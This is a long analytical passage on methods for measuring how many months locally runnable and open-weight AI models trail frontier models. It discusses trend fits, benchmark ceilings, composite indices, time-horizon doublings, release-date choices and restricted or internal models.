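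Willison also points out that Qwen3.8-27B had the same score as GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model. A look-back should use the first closed model to reach a given level, and Luna was not the frontier model. Luna came out in July 2026 and Qwen3.8-27B in August, so comparing their release dates would wrongly give a lag of one month. The scores being compared also have to come from the same version of the index, because they can change between versions. On version 4.3.2, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs GPT-5.6 Luna* no longer shows a tie, with Luna at 37 points and Qwen3.8-27B at 34.

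The lag also depends on the model's settings. The charts in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* show each model at its highest-scoring setting. Qwen3.8-27B gets its 303 points on the Progress Index at the highest reasoning effort, but 283 at low effort and 262 with reasoning off. A home user who runs the same model at a faster setting therefore has a longer lag.

Models with equal index scores can also differ in specific abilities. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that two models of this size, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, matched the GPT-5 tier, which dates from August 2025. Qwen3.5-27B beat GPT-5 at medium effort by 55 to 46 on an index of agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. But it did worse on a test that rewards correct facts and penalises invented ones, scoring −42 against GPT-5's −10.

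## Lag as the distance between two fitted trends

Both earlier methods depend on individual releases, so one missing model or one lucky score can move the lag by months. Fitting trends reduces that risk by using many models. The trend-fit lag is the horizontal distance between a straight line fitted to the frontier scores and another fitted to the local scores. Unlike the other two methods, this one assumes that scores on the chosen test rise in a straight line.

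Write the two lines as

frontier score on date *t* = *a* + *bt*

local score on date *t* = *c* + *dt*

The slopes *b* and *d* are the points gained per year, and *a* and *c* set the heights of the lines. The frontier line reaches a score *s* on the date (*s* − *a*)/*b*, and the local line reaches it on the date (*s* − *c*)/*d*. The lag at that score is the difference:

lag(*s*) = (*s* − *c*)/*d* − (*s* − *a*)/*b*

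If the slopes are equal, *s* cancels out and the lag is (*a* − *c*)/*b* at every score, so one number can describe how far behind local models are. Otherwise the lag changes with *s*. It shrinks as *s* rises if local models improve faster than the frontier, and grows if they improve more slowly.

Unequal slopes also separate two questions that people tend to treat as one. Suppose the frontier line is *g* points above the local line today. Then

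look-back lag = *g*/*b*

expected wait = *g*/*d*

The look-back lag is the time since the frontier line was at today's local level. The expected wait is the time until the local line reaches today's frontier level, so it matters more to someone deciding whether to buy a graphics card. It is also less certain, because it assumes the local trend will continue.

### Epoch AI's four lags for gaming cards

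The claim that models running on a gaming PC are 6 to 12 months behind comes from trend lines. Epoch AI used four measures in its August 2025 analysis: GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which test knowledge and reasoning; the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests; and the Elo rating from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A higher Elo rating means a model wins more often.

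For each measure, the analysis kept only the models that had the top score when they were released. It then fitted one straight line to the frontier models and another to the local ones, and averaged the distance between the lines.

| Measure | Average lag in months |
| --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 |
| LM Arena Elo | 12.4 |

The range "6 to 12 months" is therefore the spread between four averages, not a margin of error, and it does not mean that some local models are 6 months behind and others 12. The three lower figures agree well, but they are not independent, because the Artificial Analysis index included both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Without the Elo ratings, the headline range would have been 6 to 7 months.

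The slopes clearly differ in the Elo ratings, where Epoch AI found that local models gained 125 points a year and frontier models 80. A look-back lag of 12.4 months at 80 points a year implies a gap of about 83 points, so people would prefer the frontier model's answer about 62% of the time. At 125 points a year, local models would reach the frontier's current level in about 8 months, so the same two lines give a lag of about 12 months looking back and 8 looking forward.

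The gap would also shrink by 45 points a year, so the lines would meet in 22 months.

But 12.4 months is an average over about two years in which the lines were getting closer, so it overstates the lag at the end. Refitting the lines to the record-setters in Epoch AI's published tables gives an idea of how much:

| | GPQA Diamond | LM Arena Elo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier slope, points a year | 28 | 91 |
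| Local slope, points a year | 35 | 125 |
| Gap between the lines on 5 August 2025 | 13 points | 66 points |
| Look-back lag on that day | 5.6 months | 8.7 months |
| Expected wait on that day | 4.6 months | 6.3 months |

The refit reproduces the published Elo slope for local models, but its frontier slope is 91 instead of the published 80. Epoch AI probably used a slightly different set of frontier models. On both measures, the look-back lag at the end of the data is shorter than the published average, by about two months on GPQA Diamond and almost four on Elo.

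The lag between the fitted trends can also differ from the lag between actual models. The actual look-back lag on GPQA Diamond that day was 8.0 months, because the best local model had not yet passed o1.

### Should anyone expect the Elo lines to meet?

If the refitted trends continued, the local line would meet the frontier line in mid-2027 and then rise above it. That is impossible by definition, because a local model with the highest score of all would be the frontier model. At least one of the trends therefore has to change by then.

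The local trend appears to have slowed already. The best local model was 130 points behind the frontier on 1 August 2023, when Vicuna-13B came out, and 57 points behind on 24 June 2024, when Google released Gemma 2 27B. Over the next 13 months, the best local score rose by 96 points, but the best frontier score rose by 115, so the gap grew to 76 points. Local models did all their catching up in the first year, but the regression spreads it over two years.

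The lines are also fitted to very few points, since only seven local models and eight frontier models set an Elo record in the tables. Epoch AI estimated uncertainty by refitting the lines to 500 bootstrap samples of the models and using the middle 90% of the resulting slopes as a confidence interval. It published no such interval for the lag, which also depends on the heights of the lines.

The standard formulas for regression errors give a rough 90% interval of about 37 to 95 points for the gap between the refitted Elo lines in August 2025, or 5 to 13 months at the frontier's slope. The gap could be closing by 9 to 58 points a year, so the lines could meet in about one year or in seven. These intervals are too narrow, because the formulas assume that the trends are straight and that each model's distance from its line is independent of the others.

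A better bootstrap would refit both lines in each sample, calculate the lag from them, and report the middle 90% of the lags. With only seven models it would still be unreliable, because about a third of the samples would leave out any given model.

### Scores that cannot pass 100%

Unlike Elo ratings, test scores have a maximum. The refitted frontier line for GPQA Diamond passes 100% in December 2025, and the steeper local line meets it in September 2027, at a score of about 150%.

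A ceiling on scores can make local models seem to be catching up when they are not. Suppose a model's score follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, score = 1/(1 + e^−*x*), where *x* is its ability. Frontier ability rises by 2 units a year, and local ability is always six months, or 1 unit, behind. When the frontier is at *x* = 0, the frontier model scores 50% and the local model scores 27%. When the frontier reaches *x* = 3, they score 95% and 88%. The gap has shrunk from 23 percentage points to 7, but the lag is still six months.

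The usual remedy is to fit logistic curves instead of straight lines. Epoch AI calls logistic curves more appropriate for percentage scores but found that both gave very similar results. That is plausible for data ending in August 2025, since most of the scores were in the middle of the range, where a logistic curve is nearly straight. If the same regression were run now, the results would not be as similar, because the best score is above 96%.

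A composite index such as the ECI has no such ceiling. It uses a logistic curve to link its scale to the scores on each test. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. But Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available measure of AI capability has units of constant size, so a straight trend in the index may be curved in whatever the index is meant to measure. This objection matters more for trend-fit lags than for threshold crossings, because stretching part of the scale doesn't change when a model crosses a threshold.

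### The bend in 2024

A single straight line also fails if progress changes speed, as frontier progress did when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On the fourth, based on the WeirdML programming tasks, one straight line predicted best.

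The date of the bend is less certain. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. It also found that the slope rose from about 8 to about 15 ECI points a year, rather than from 6 to 14.

For a local model near the bend, the choice of line can matter more than anything else. Phi-4 came out in December 2024 with an ECI score of 131.0 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. Three ways of dating that level give three lags:

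| How to date the frontier's arrival at 131.0 | Date | Phi-4's lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extend the reasoning line backwards | April 2024 | 8.3 |
| Use the non-reasoning line | June 2024 | 5.9 |
| Use the first model that scored as high, o1-mini | September 2024 | 3.0 |

The first answer is the least defensible, because there were no reasoning models in April 2024. Fitting a single line across the bend is a similar mistake, and the August 2025 regression did this for both the frontier and local models, with a separate line for each. Local models jumped a few months after the frontier did, when developers began to release small reasoning models. The average lag from that regression therefore mixes the periods before, between and after the two jumps.

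### Converting a score gap into months

The formula *g*/*b* converts any published score gap into a lag, given a slope. At 14 points a year, the 8-point ECI gap between closed and open-weight models equals about seven months. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points for the gap, which makes the lag 6.0 to 9.4 months.

Seven months is close to the six months from the stricter look-back rule. It is not comparable with Epoch AI's four months because the conversion does not allow for ties.

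An average slope can still be wrong for a particular range of scores. In October 2025, Epoch AI said an average gap of about 7 points was similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, which came out 3.7 months apart. In May 2026, it said a gap of 8 points was similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out 8.5 months apart. The two gaps are nearly equal in points, but the frontier took more than twice as long to cover the second.

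The gap and the slope should also come from the same edition of the index, because scores shift between editions. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro, the open-weight and closed leaders in late April 2026, were 7.8 points apart in the May data and 10.7 in the September data. At 14 points a year, that moves the lag from 6.6 months to 9.1, although neither model had changed.

The slope of 14 comes from the September edition, so the calculation above mixes editions. In the May edition, the frontier gained only about 12 points in the year from o3 to GPT-5.5 Pro. At that rate, the 8-point gap corresponds to a lag of 8 months.

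### Lags counted in doublings

Some measures grow exponentially. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports a model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines this as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with 50% success. The frontier's horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

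The logarithm of a quantity that doubles at a steady rate rises in a straight line, so the same method works. The lag becomes the number of doublings between the two models times the doubling time:

lag = doubling time × log₂(frontier horizon / local horizon)

GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A reader's comment on *How far behind are open models* gives 58 minutes for the open-weight Kimi K2, which METR tested in November 2025. The ratio is 2.4, or 1.24 doublings. At seven months per doubling, Kimi K2 was 8.7 months of progress behind GPT-5, and at 3.6 months per doubling it was 4.5 months behind. The slower rate fits better with the fact that the commenter rates Kimi K2 on a par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model from more than eight months earlier. The faster rate describes a later period, so it is unsuitable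 for looking back from 2025.

A new estimate of the doubling time changes every lag calculated from it. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the frontier's time horizon on cyber tasks doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. For an open-weight model with half the frontier's horizon, the revision alone would have cut the calculated lag from 8 months to 4.7.

The computing allowed per task can matter even more. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports a study by Lyptus Research that found a doubling time of 5.7 months and an open-weight lag of 5.7 months, or one doubling. In the same study, the closed model GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. That is a difference of 1.76 doublings, or ten months of progress at the study's rate.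 A lag in doublings therefore means little unless both models had the same token budget. A home computer may take a very long time to produce ten million tokens.

Time horizons are so far of limited use for measuring the lag of models that run on gaming PCs. The last two open-weight models that METR had added to its list by May 2026, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, are too large for a 32 GB graphics card. METR also called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had, so the frontier side of the ratio was becoming uncertain.

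According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon when the ECI launched. At that ratio, the open-weight gap of 8 points is 1.6 doublings, or 5.8 months at the latest doubling time. That is close to the six months from the look-back method, although the ratio may have changed since the launch.

### What 2026 data add

Epoch AI's newer estimates of the lag are for open-weight models of any size. It found lags of four months on the ECI, 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks and, in September 2026, about 7 months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. The best score on the furniture test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. If the rise was steady, a 7-month lag means a gap of about 36 percentage points.

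The regression for gaming cards is now more than a year old, but the September 2026 ECI data include enough small models for a rough replacement. Since reasoning models arrived, five downloadable models within the August 2025 study's size limits have set a local record in these data:

| Local model | Release | ECI score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 131.0 |
| Magistral Small 1.0 | June 2025 | 134.2 |
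| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 136.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 142.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145.0 |

A line through these scores rises by 10 points a year, and the frontier line rises by 14. On 14 April 2026, when Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B came out, the lines were 16 points apart. The look-back lag was almost 14 months and the expected wait was 19 months. The wait was longer than the look-back lag, the reverse of the Elo result, and the lines were moving apart.

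Five models are too few to show that local models are falling behind. The data also lack some strong small models, such as EXAONE 4.0 32B and Qwen3.5-27B, and including them could raise the local line. The look-back lag of about a year is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the local slope. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scored above every frontier model released before o3 but below o3 itself, which had come out 11.9 months earlier.

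Local models appear to be catching up with the frontier on Elo ratings but falling behind on the ECI, and each comparison uses only a handful of models. For now, it seems safest to assume that the local and frontier trends are parallel. The frontier slope can then be used to estimate both how long ago the frontier was at local models' current level and how long local models will take to reach the frontier's current level.

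Even the frontier slope may be out of date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. At 28 ECI points a year, a gap of 8 points would equal a lag of only 3.4 months. By 1 September 2026, public models had not shown such a doubling. No model in Epoch AI's data had beaten the score that Claude Fable 5 set on 9 June, and the trend line was almost 3 points above that score.

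## Which frontier model and which date to count from

All three kinds of lag depend on when the frontier reached some score. That date depends on which models count as the frontier and on which event counts as a model's arrival. There are at least five reasonable choices of model, and they answer different questions:

| Reference | Question the lag answers |
| --- | --- |
| Best public model | How long ago could anyone first use something this good? |
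| Best model of one company | How long ago did this company's product get this good? |
| Best public model at an ordinary setting and price | How long ago could a typical customer use something this good? |
| Best model, including those with restricted access | How long ago could selected organisations use something this good? |
| Best model, including internal ones | How long ago did something this good first exist? |

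On a given test, adding models to the reference group can lengthen the lag but cannot shorten it. The lag behind all public models is therefore at least as long as the lag behind any one company's public models, and counting internal models as well gives a lag at least as long as either.

### One company or all of them

The choice of company alone can move the answer by almost a year. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, the best local model in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, scored 145.0 on the ECI and came out on 14 April 2026. Five American companies had a closed model at that level by then:

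| Company | First closed model at 145.0 or above | Release | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11.9 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 5 June 2025 | 10.3 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 9.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 6.5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 0.2 |

The local model was a year behind the frontier but only six days behind Meta, mostly because Meta was late. Someone deciding whether to cancel a Claude subscription might reasonably care about the Anthropic row. But an average over companies is hard to interpret, because including a slower company makes local models look better. The average lag is 9.5 months for the first four companies and drops to 7.6 months when Meta is added.

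Google's position also depends on a very small difference. The March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6. If that score counts as a tie, Google was first and the local model was 12.5 months behind the frontier.

### Announced in December, released in April

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, and Epoch AI's May 2026 data include both dates. On 25 July 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, an open-weight model that scored 145.8 on the ECI to o3's 147.3. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either score. If the two scores count as a match, the open-weight model was 7.1 months behind o3's announcement but only 3.3 months behind its release.

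That model has 235 billion parameters, far too many for a gaming PC, but the choice of date affects the measured lag of local models just as much. Counting from o3's announcement would increase Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B's lag from 11.9 months to 15.8.

For OpenAI's o3, the release date is the better choice, because the model OpenAI announced was not the one it released. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI abstract reasoning puzzles, tested both. The December preview solved 76% of the first puzzle set, and 88% with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 solved 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort. At high effort it answered only 37 of 100 puzzles, too few for a reliable score.

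OpenAI confirmed that the two models differed. It had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, and it did not offer customers as much computation as the preview had used.

A lag counted from December therefore needs December scores. The ECI score of 147 is for the April version, so the lag of 7.1 months combines one model's score with another model's date. One could still count from the announcement on ARC-AGI-1, but a local model would then have to reach 76% rather than 53% to match o3.

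A delay of a few days between a model's limited release and its wider release makes little difference to a lag measured in months. For example, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in September 2026 and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days" (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*).

### When a local model arrives

A local model can have four release dates: when the developer announces it, when the developer offers it on its own servers, when the developer publishes the weights, and when someone makes a quantized copy that works in the software people use at home. These can all fall on the same day or weeks apart.

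Raschka gets a lag of 95 days for Kimi K3 by counting back from the release of its weights. Epoch AI dates the model to 16 July 2026, around its unveiling, which would make the lag about 85 days. For a home user, the date of an announcement or of access through someone else's server is too early, because neither lets them run the model on their own hardware.

Neither the publication date nor the version release date in Epoch AI's May data is safe to use for every model. The open-weight Qwen2.5-14B has a publication date of 19 September 2024, when the Qwen2.5 family came out, and a version release date of 26 February 2025. Using the version release date would make the model appear to arrive more than five months late. For o3, the version release date is the right one, and the publication date is when the model was announced.

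The last of the four dates matters most for a gaming PC, but the dates that Epoch AI and Raschka use don't include the wait for a working quantized copy. A model that needs quantization to fit on the card doesn't count as local until that copy exists. A two-week wait would add half a month to the lag.

The two dates should also mark the same kind of event. A sensible pair is the first day an ordinary customer could use the frontier model and the first day someone with the stated hardware could run the local one. Counting from the frontier model's announcement to the release of a quantized local copy makes the lag too long, and counting from the frontier model's release to the local model's announcement makes it too short.

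### Effort, Pro versions and price

Many models can spend more or less computation on an answer. OpenAI also sells "Pro" versions of some models, which spend more than the standard ones. Epoch AI's September data include three pairs that OpenAI released on the same day:

| Model | Standard ECI score | Pro ECI score | Difference in months at 14 points a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.5 |
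| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 2.6 |

The uncertainty ranges overlap within each pair, but the Pro version scores higher every time. These versions often define the frontier: five of the 13 reasoning models that set an ECI record were OpenAI Pro versions. (Google also puts "Pro" in its models' names, but there it does not mean an extra-computation version of a standard model.)

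Excluding the Pro versions shortens Kimi K3's lag by seven weeks. Kimi K3 scored 157.3, a level that GPT-5.4 Pro reached on 5 March 2026. The first non-Pro model to reach it was GPT-5.5, on 23 April. The exclusion doesn't change the lag of Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, because the standard o3 was the first model above its level.

The ECI can't show the effect of every setting. In Epoch AI's May data, GPT-5.5 has the same ECI score with no thinking, at low effort and at extra-high effort. Artificial Analysis scores settings separately.

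The best setting can be expensive. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* puts the cost of running its Intelligence Index on the model at $3,013, or $1.67 per task. In November, about two and a half months after GPT-6 Astra came out, GPT-6.2 Sol matched its score at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). For a customer who could afford only the cheaper model, the frontier may have reached this level about two and a half months later.

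People who run a model on a home computer don't pay per token, but they will only wait so long for an answer. It seems fair either to run both models at their best setting or to limit both to the time a home user would accept. Comparing a frontier model at maximum effort with a local model at its fastest setting would count a difference in settings as a lag.

### The software around the model

Another choice is the agent software, the program that lets a model read files, run commands and check its work over many steps. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports coding index scores that each reflect a model and its program together. GPT-6 Astra scored 67 in OpenAI's Codex, Claude Fable 5 scored about the same in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Fable 5.1 led with 70.

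A local model tested in a weaker program could appear months further behind than it is. Running both models in the same program avoids this, but that program may suit one of them better. Letting each model use the best program available for it is closer to what customers get.

A token budget can also separate models with similar scores. GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort and scored 2 points higher. The difference would probably be larger with a budget too small for GPT-5.6 Sol to finish its work. A larger budget can improve results as much as ten months of progress, as GPT-5.3 Codex's results on cyber tasks showed.

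### Models with restricted access

Some frontier models are available only to selected customers. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of organisations because of its hacking abilities (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first model of this class for general use, 63 days later, on 9 June.

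Counting from Mythos Preview instead of Fable 5 adds those 63 days to the lag at any level that both models reached and no earlier public model did. In the look-back for a 32 GB card, the best local model on 3 December was at least 5.8 months behind, counting from Fable 5's release. If Mythos Preview would also have scored at least 306 on that index, the local model was at least 7.9 months behind the restricted frontier. Epoch AI's September data have no score for Mythos Preview, so the same comparison isn't possible on the ECI.

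The difference may also depend on the test. AWS (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to a small group of customers, as the same model as Fable 5 but without the safety classifiers. The classifiers stop Fable 5 from helping with some cyber and biology tasks. The two models should score about the same in most subjects, but Fable 5 could do worse on a hacking test because it refuses some of the tasks.

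Governments can also change who has access. In June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and a similar directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). A staircase of public models normally keeps Fable 5's original date despite the suspension, because it records when the public first had access to each level.

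### Models inside the laboratories

Epoch AI and Raschka both warn that laboratories may have stronger models than they have released. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had one, an internal "Model 2" that it had no plans to release, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff were using it heavily for coding and other work. It was noticeably better than Mythos 5, though by less than Mythos improved on Claude Opus 4.6.

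That comparison gives a very rough upper limit on Model 2's lead. Fable 5 scored 7.5 ECI points above Opus 4.6, which is about six months of progress at 14 points a year. If Fable 5 is a fair substitute for Mythos, Model 2 was less than about six months of progress ahead of Mythos 5.

The lead may have grown since. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that an Anthropic mathematician had used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This report is strong evidence of a hidden lead, but it doesn't give a benchmark score to compare with a local model's.

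The main reason to count only public models is that outsiders can test them and check their release dates. Internal models often have no published score. They often have no clear starting date either, because companies train many exploratory versions and a model improves during training. Even Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvement. Developers of open-weight models presumably have unreleased versions too, so comparing internal frontier models with published local ones would be uneven.

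The main argument against counting from public release is that the measured lag then depends partly on release policy. Suppose local models are six months behind. If the laboratories had released every frontier model three months later, and local models had come out on the same dates, the measured lag would be three months, although no local model would be any better. If the laboratories stopped releasing frontier models altogether, local models would eventually pass the last public one, and the measured lag would be zero however strong the laboratories' internal models were.

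Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic has said it may hold back. A shrinking lag in 2027 could therefore mean that local models are catching up, that the companies are waiting longer to release their frontier models, or both.

The public lag is still the most useful measure for someone deciding whether to buy a graphics card, because it compares products that people can use. But someone asking how much warning the world gets before a dangerous ability reaches home computers should count from the date when there is good evidence that any model has the ability. For Mythos Preview's hacking skills, that date was no later than 7 April 2026, two months before the public could use a model of its class.

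## Which test supplies the score

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which would put it at most two months behind the frontier. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, ran its own tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and level on cyber tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

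DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, had a similar spread of results. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about as good as closed models from two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) found it level with GPT-5, from August 2025. The table below adds results from two other testers. Each lag is the time between the closed model's release and the open-weight model's.

| Source of the scores | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
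| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | at least Opus 4.7: 2.0 months or less | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4: about 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, as counted by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4: 3.4 months | 2.2 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6: 4.3 months | Opus 4.5: 5.0 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2: 6.1 months | GPT-5: 8.5 months |
| AISI, long cyber tasks | Opus 4.5: 6.7 months | below Sonnet 4.5: more than 6.8 months |

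CAISI ran both models on data-centre GPUs, so neither is a local model, but the choice of test affects local models in the same way.

### Tests near their ceiling

CAISI's scores on individual tests explain much of the disagreement. All are percentages:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SMT 2025 | school mathematics contest | 97.8 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
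| GPQA Diamond | science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing reported software bugs | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| PortBench | rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | turning known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

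GLM-5.2 beats Mythos Preview on the mathematics contest but scores only about half as high as it on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps unpublished.

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. On the mathematics contest, GLM-5.2's lead over Mythos Preview amounts to fewer than two of the 58 problems. The wording of the prompt also affected scores. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and without it the scores on the mathematics tests were 5 to 10% lower. That drop is larger than the difference between any two of the five models CAISI compared on these tests.

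GPQA Diamond has the same problem. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview all score within two points of GLM-5.2, and the standard error is also about two points. A look-back could therefore start from any of these models, although they came out months apart.

The ceiling explains only part of the difference between tests, because GLM-5.2 is also weaker at some kinds of work than at others. Even when we compare odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which reduces the ceiling's effect, Mythos Preview's odds are 1.2 times GLM-5.2's on GPQA Diamond and 5.6 times on PortBench.

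A test can also be too hard to measure a lag. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks. Closed models began to solve some of the tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3, released that July, has since solved some too. This gives a lag of about half a year at the lowest possible threshold, a score above 0%, but no lag can be measured yet at higher thresholds.

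A test between these two extremes can stop being useful quickly. In August 2026, the blogger datamager estimated when the best models would score above 90% on each test in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. They had already done so on GPQA Diamond, and datamager expected them to do so on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in about October and on the physics test CritPt in early 2027. The current version of the index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, has dropped GPQA Diamond and uses harder versions of the other two.

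### Putting many tests on one scale

A composite index can remain useful after testers stop using the individual tests in it. The simplest kind averages the scores, but this only works if every model has scores on the same tests. Models released two years apart rarely do, because testers switch to harder questions in the meantime.

Exam boards face a similar problem when students sit different papers. Their solution, item response theory, estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. CAISI uses the simplest version, the one-parameter logistic model:

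*p* = σ(*θ* − *δ*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*)

Here *p* is the probability that a model solves a task, *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI then rescales ability so that a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, as in chess ratings.

In CAISI's May results, GPT-5.5 had 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. A difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. What this means in percentage points depends on the task:

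| Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Score gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | 10% | 61% | 51 points |
| Medium | 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| Easy | 90% | 99% | 9 points |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, but a test of easy tasks would make the two models look almost equal.

The same formula can link models that have no test in common. Suppose model A took only an old test and solved 50% of it. Model C took only a new test and solved 60%. Model B took both, solving 90% of the old test and 20% of the new one. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume all tasks within a test are equally hard, and set the old test's difficulty to 0.

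1. A solved half of the old test, so its ability is also 0. B solved 90%, which puts its ability at ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2.

2. B solved only 20% of the new test, so that test's difficulty is 1.4 above B's ability, at 3.6.

3. C solved 60% of the new test, so its ability is 0.4 above that, at 4.0.

C is therefore 4.0 units above A and would probably solve 98% of the old test. But this result depends entirely on B. If B had solved 98% of the old test instead of 90%, C's estimated ability would be 5.7. A saturated test links models unreliably because a few questions near the ceiling can change the estimated ability of every model on the other side of the link.

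Real indices have many such links. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The paper estimates the scale from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations.

The ECI has one more parameter than CAISI's model because Epoch AI fits each model's overall score on a benchmark, while CAISI fits the results of individual tasks. As models improve, their scores rise gradually on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks, and steeply on one whose tasks are all about equally hard. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty. WeirdML and the ARC-AGI puzzles have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 gains 20 percentage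 points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

A test's slope can be used to convert a score gap into months. Going from 40% to 60% takes about 10 ECI points on WeirdML and 4 on ARC-AGI. The frontier gains 14 ECI points a year, so that gap equals almost nine months on WeirdML and a little over three on ARC-AGI. The steeper test also gives a more precise lag, since an error of a few percentage points changes the result by fewer months. But it can compare only a narrower range of models, because those outside that range all score near 0% or 100%.

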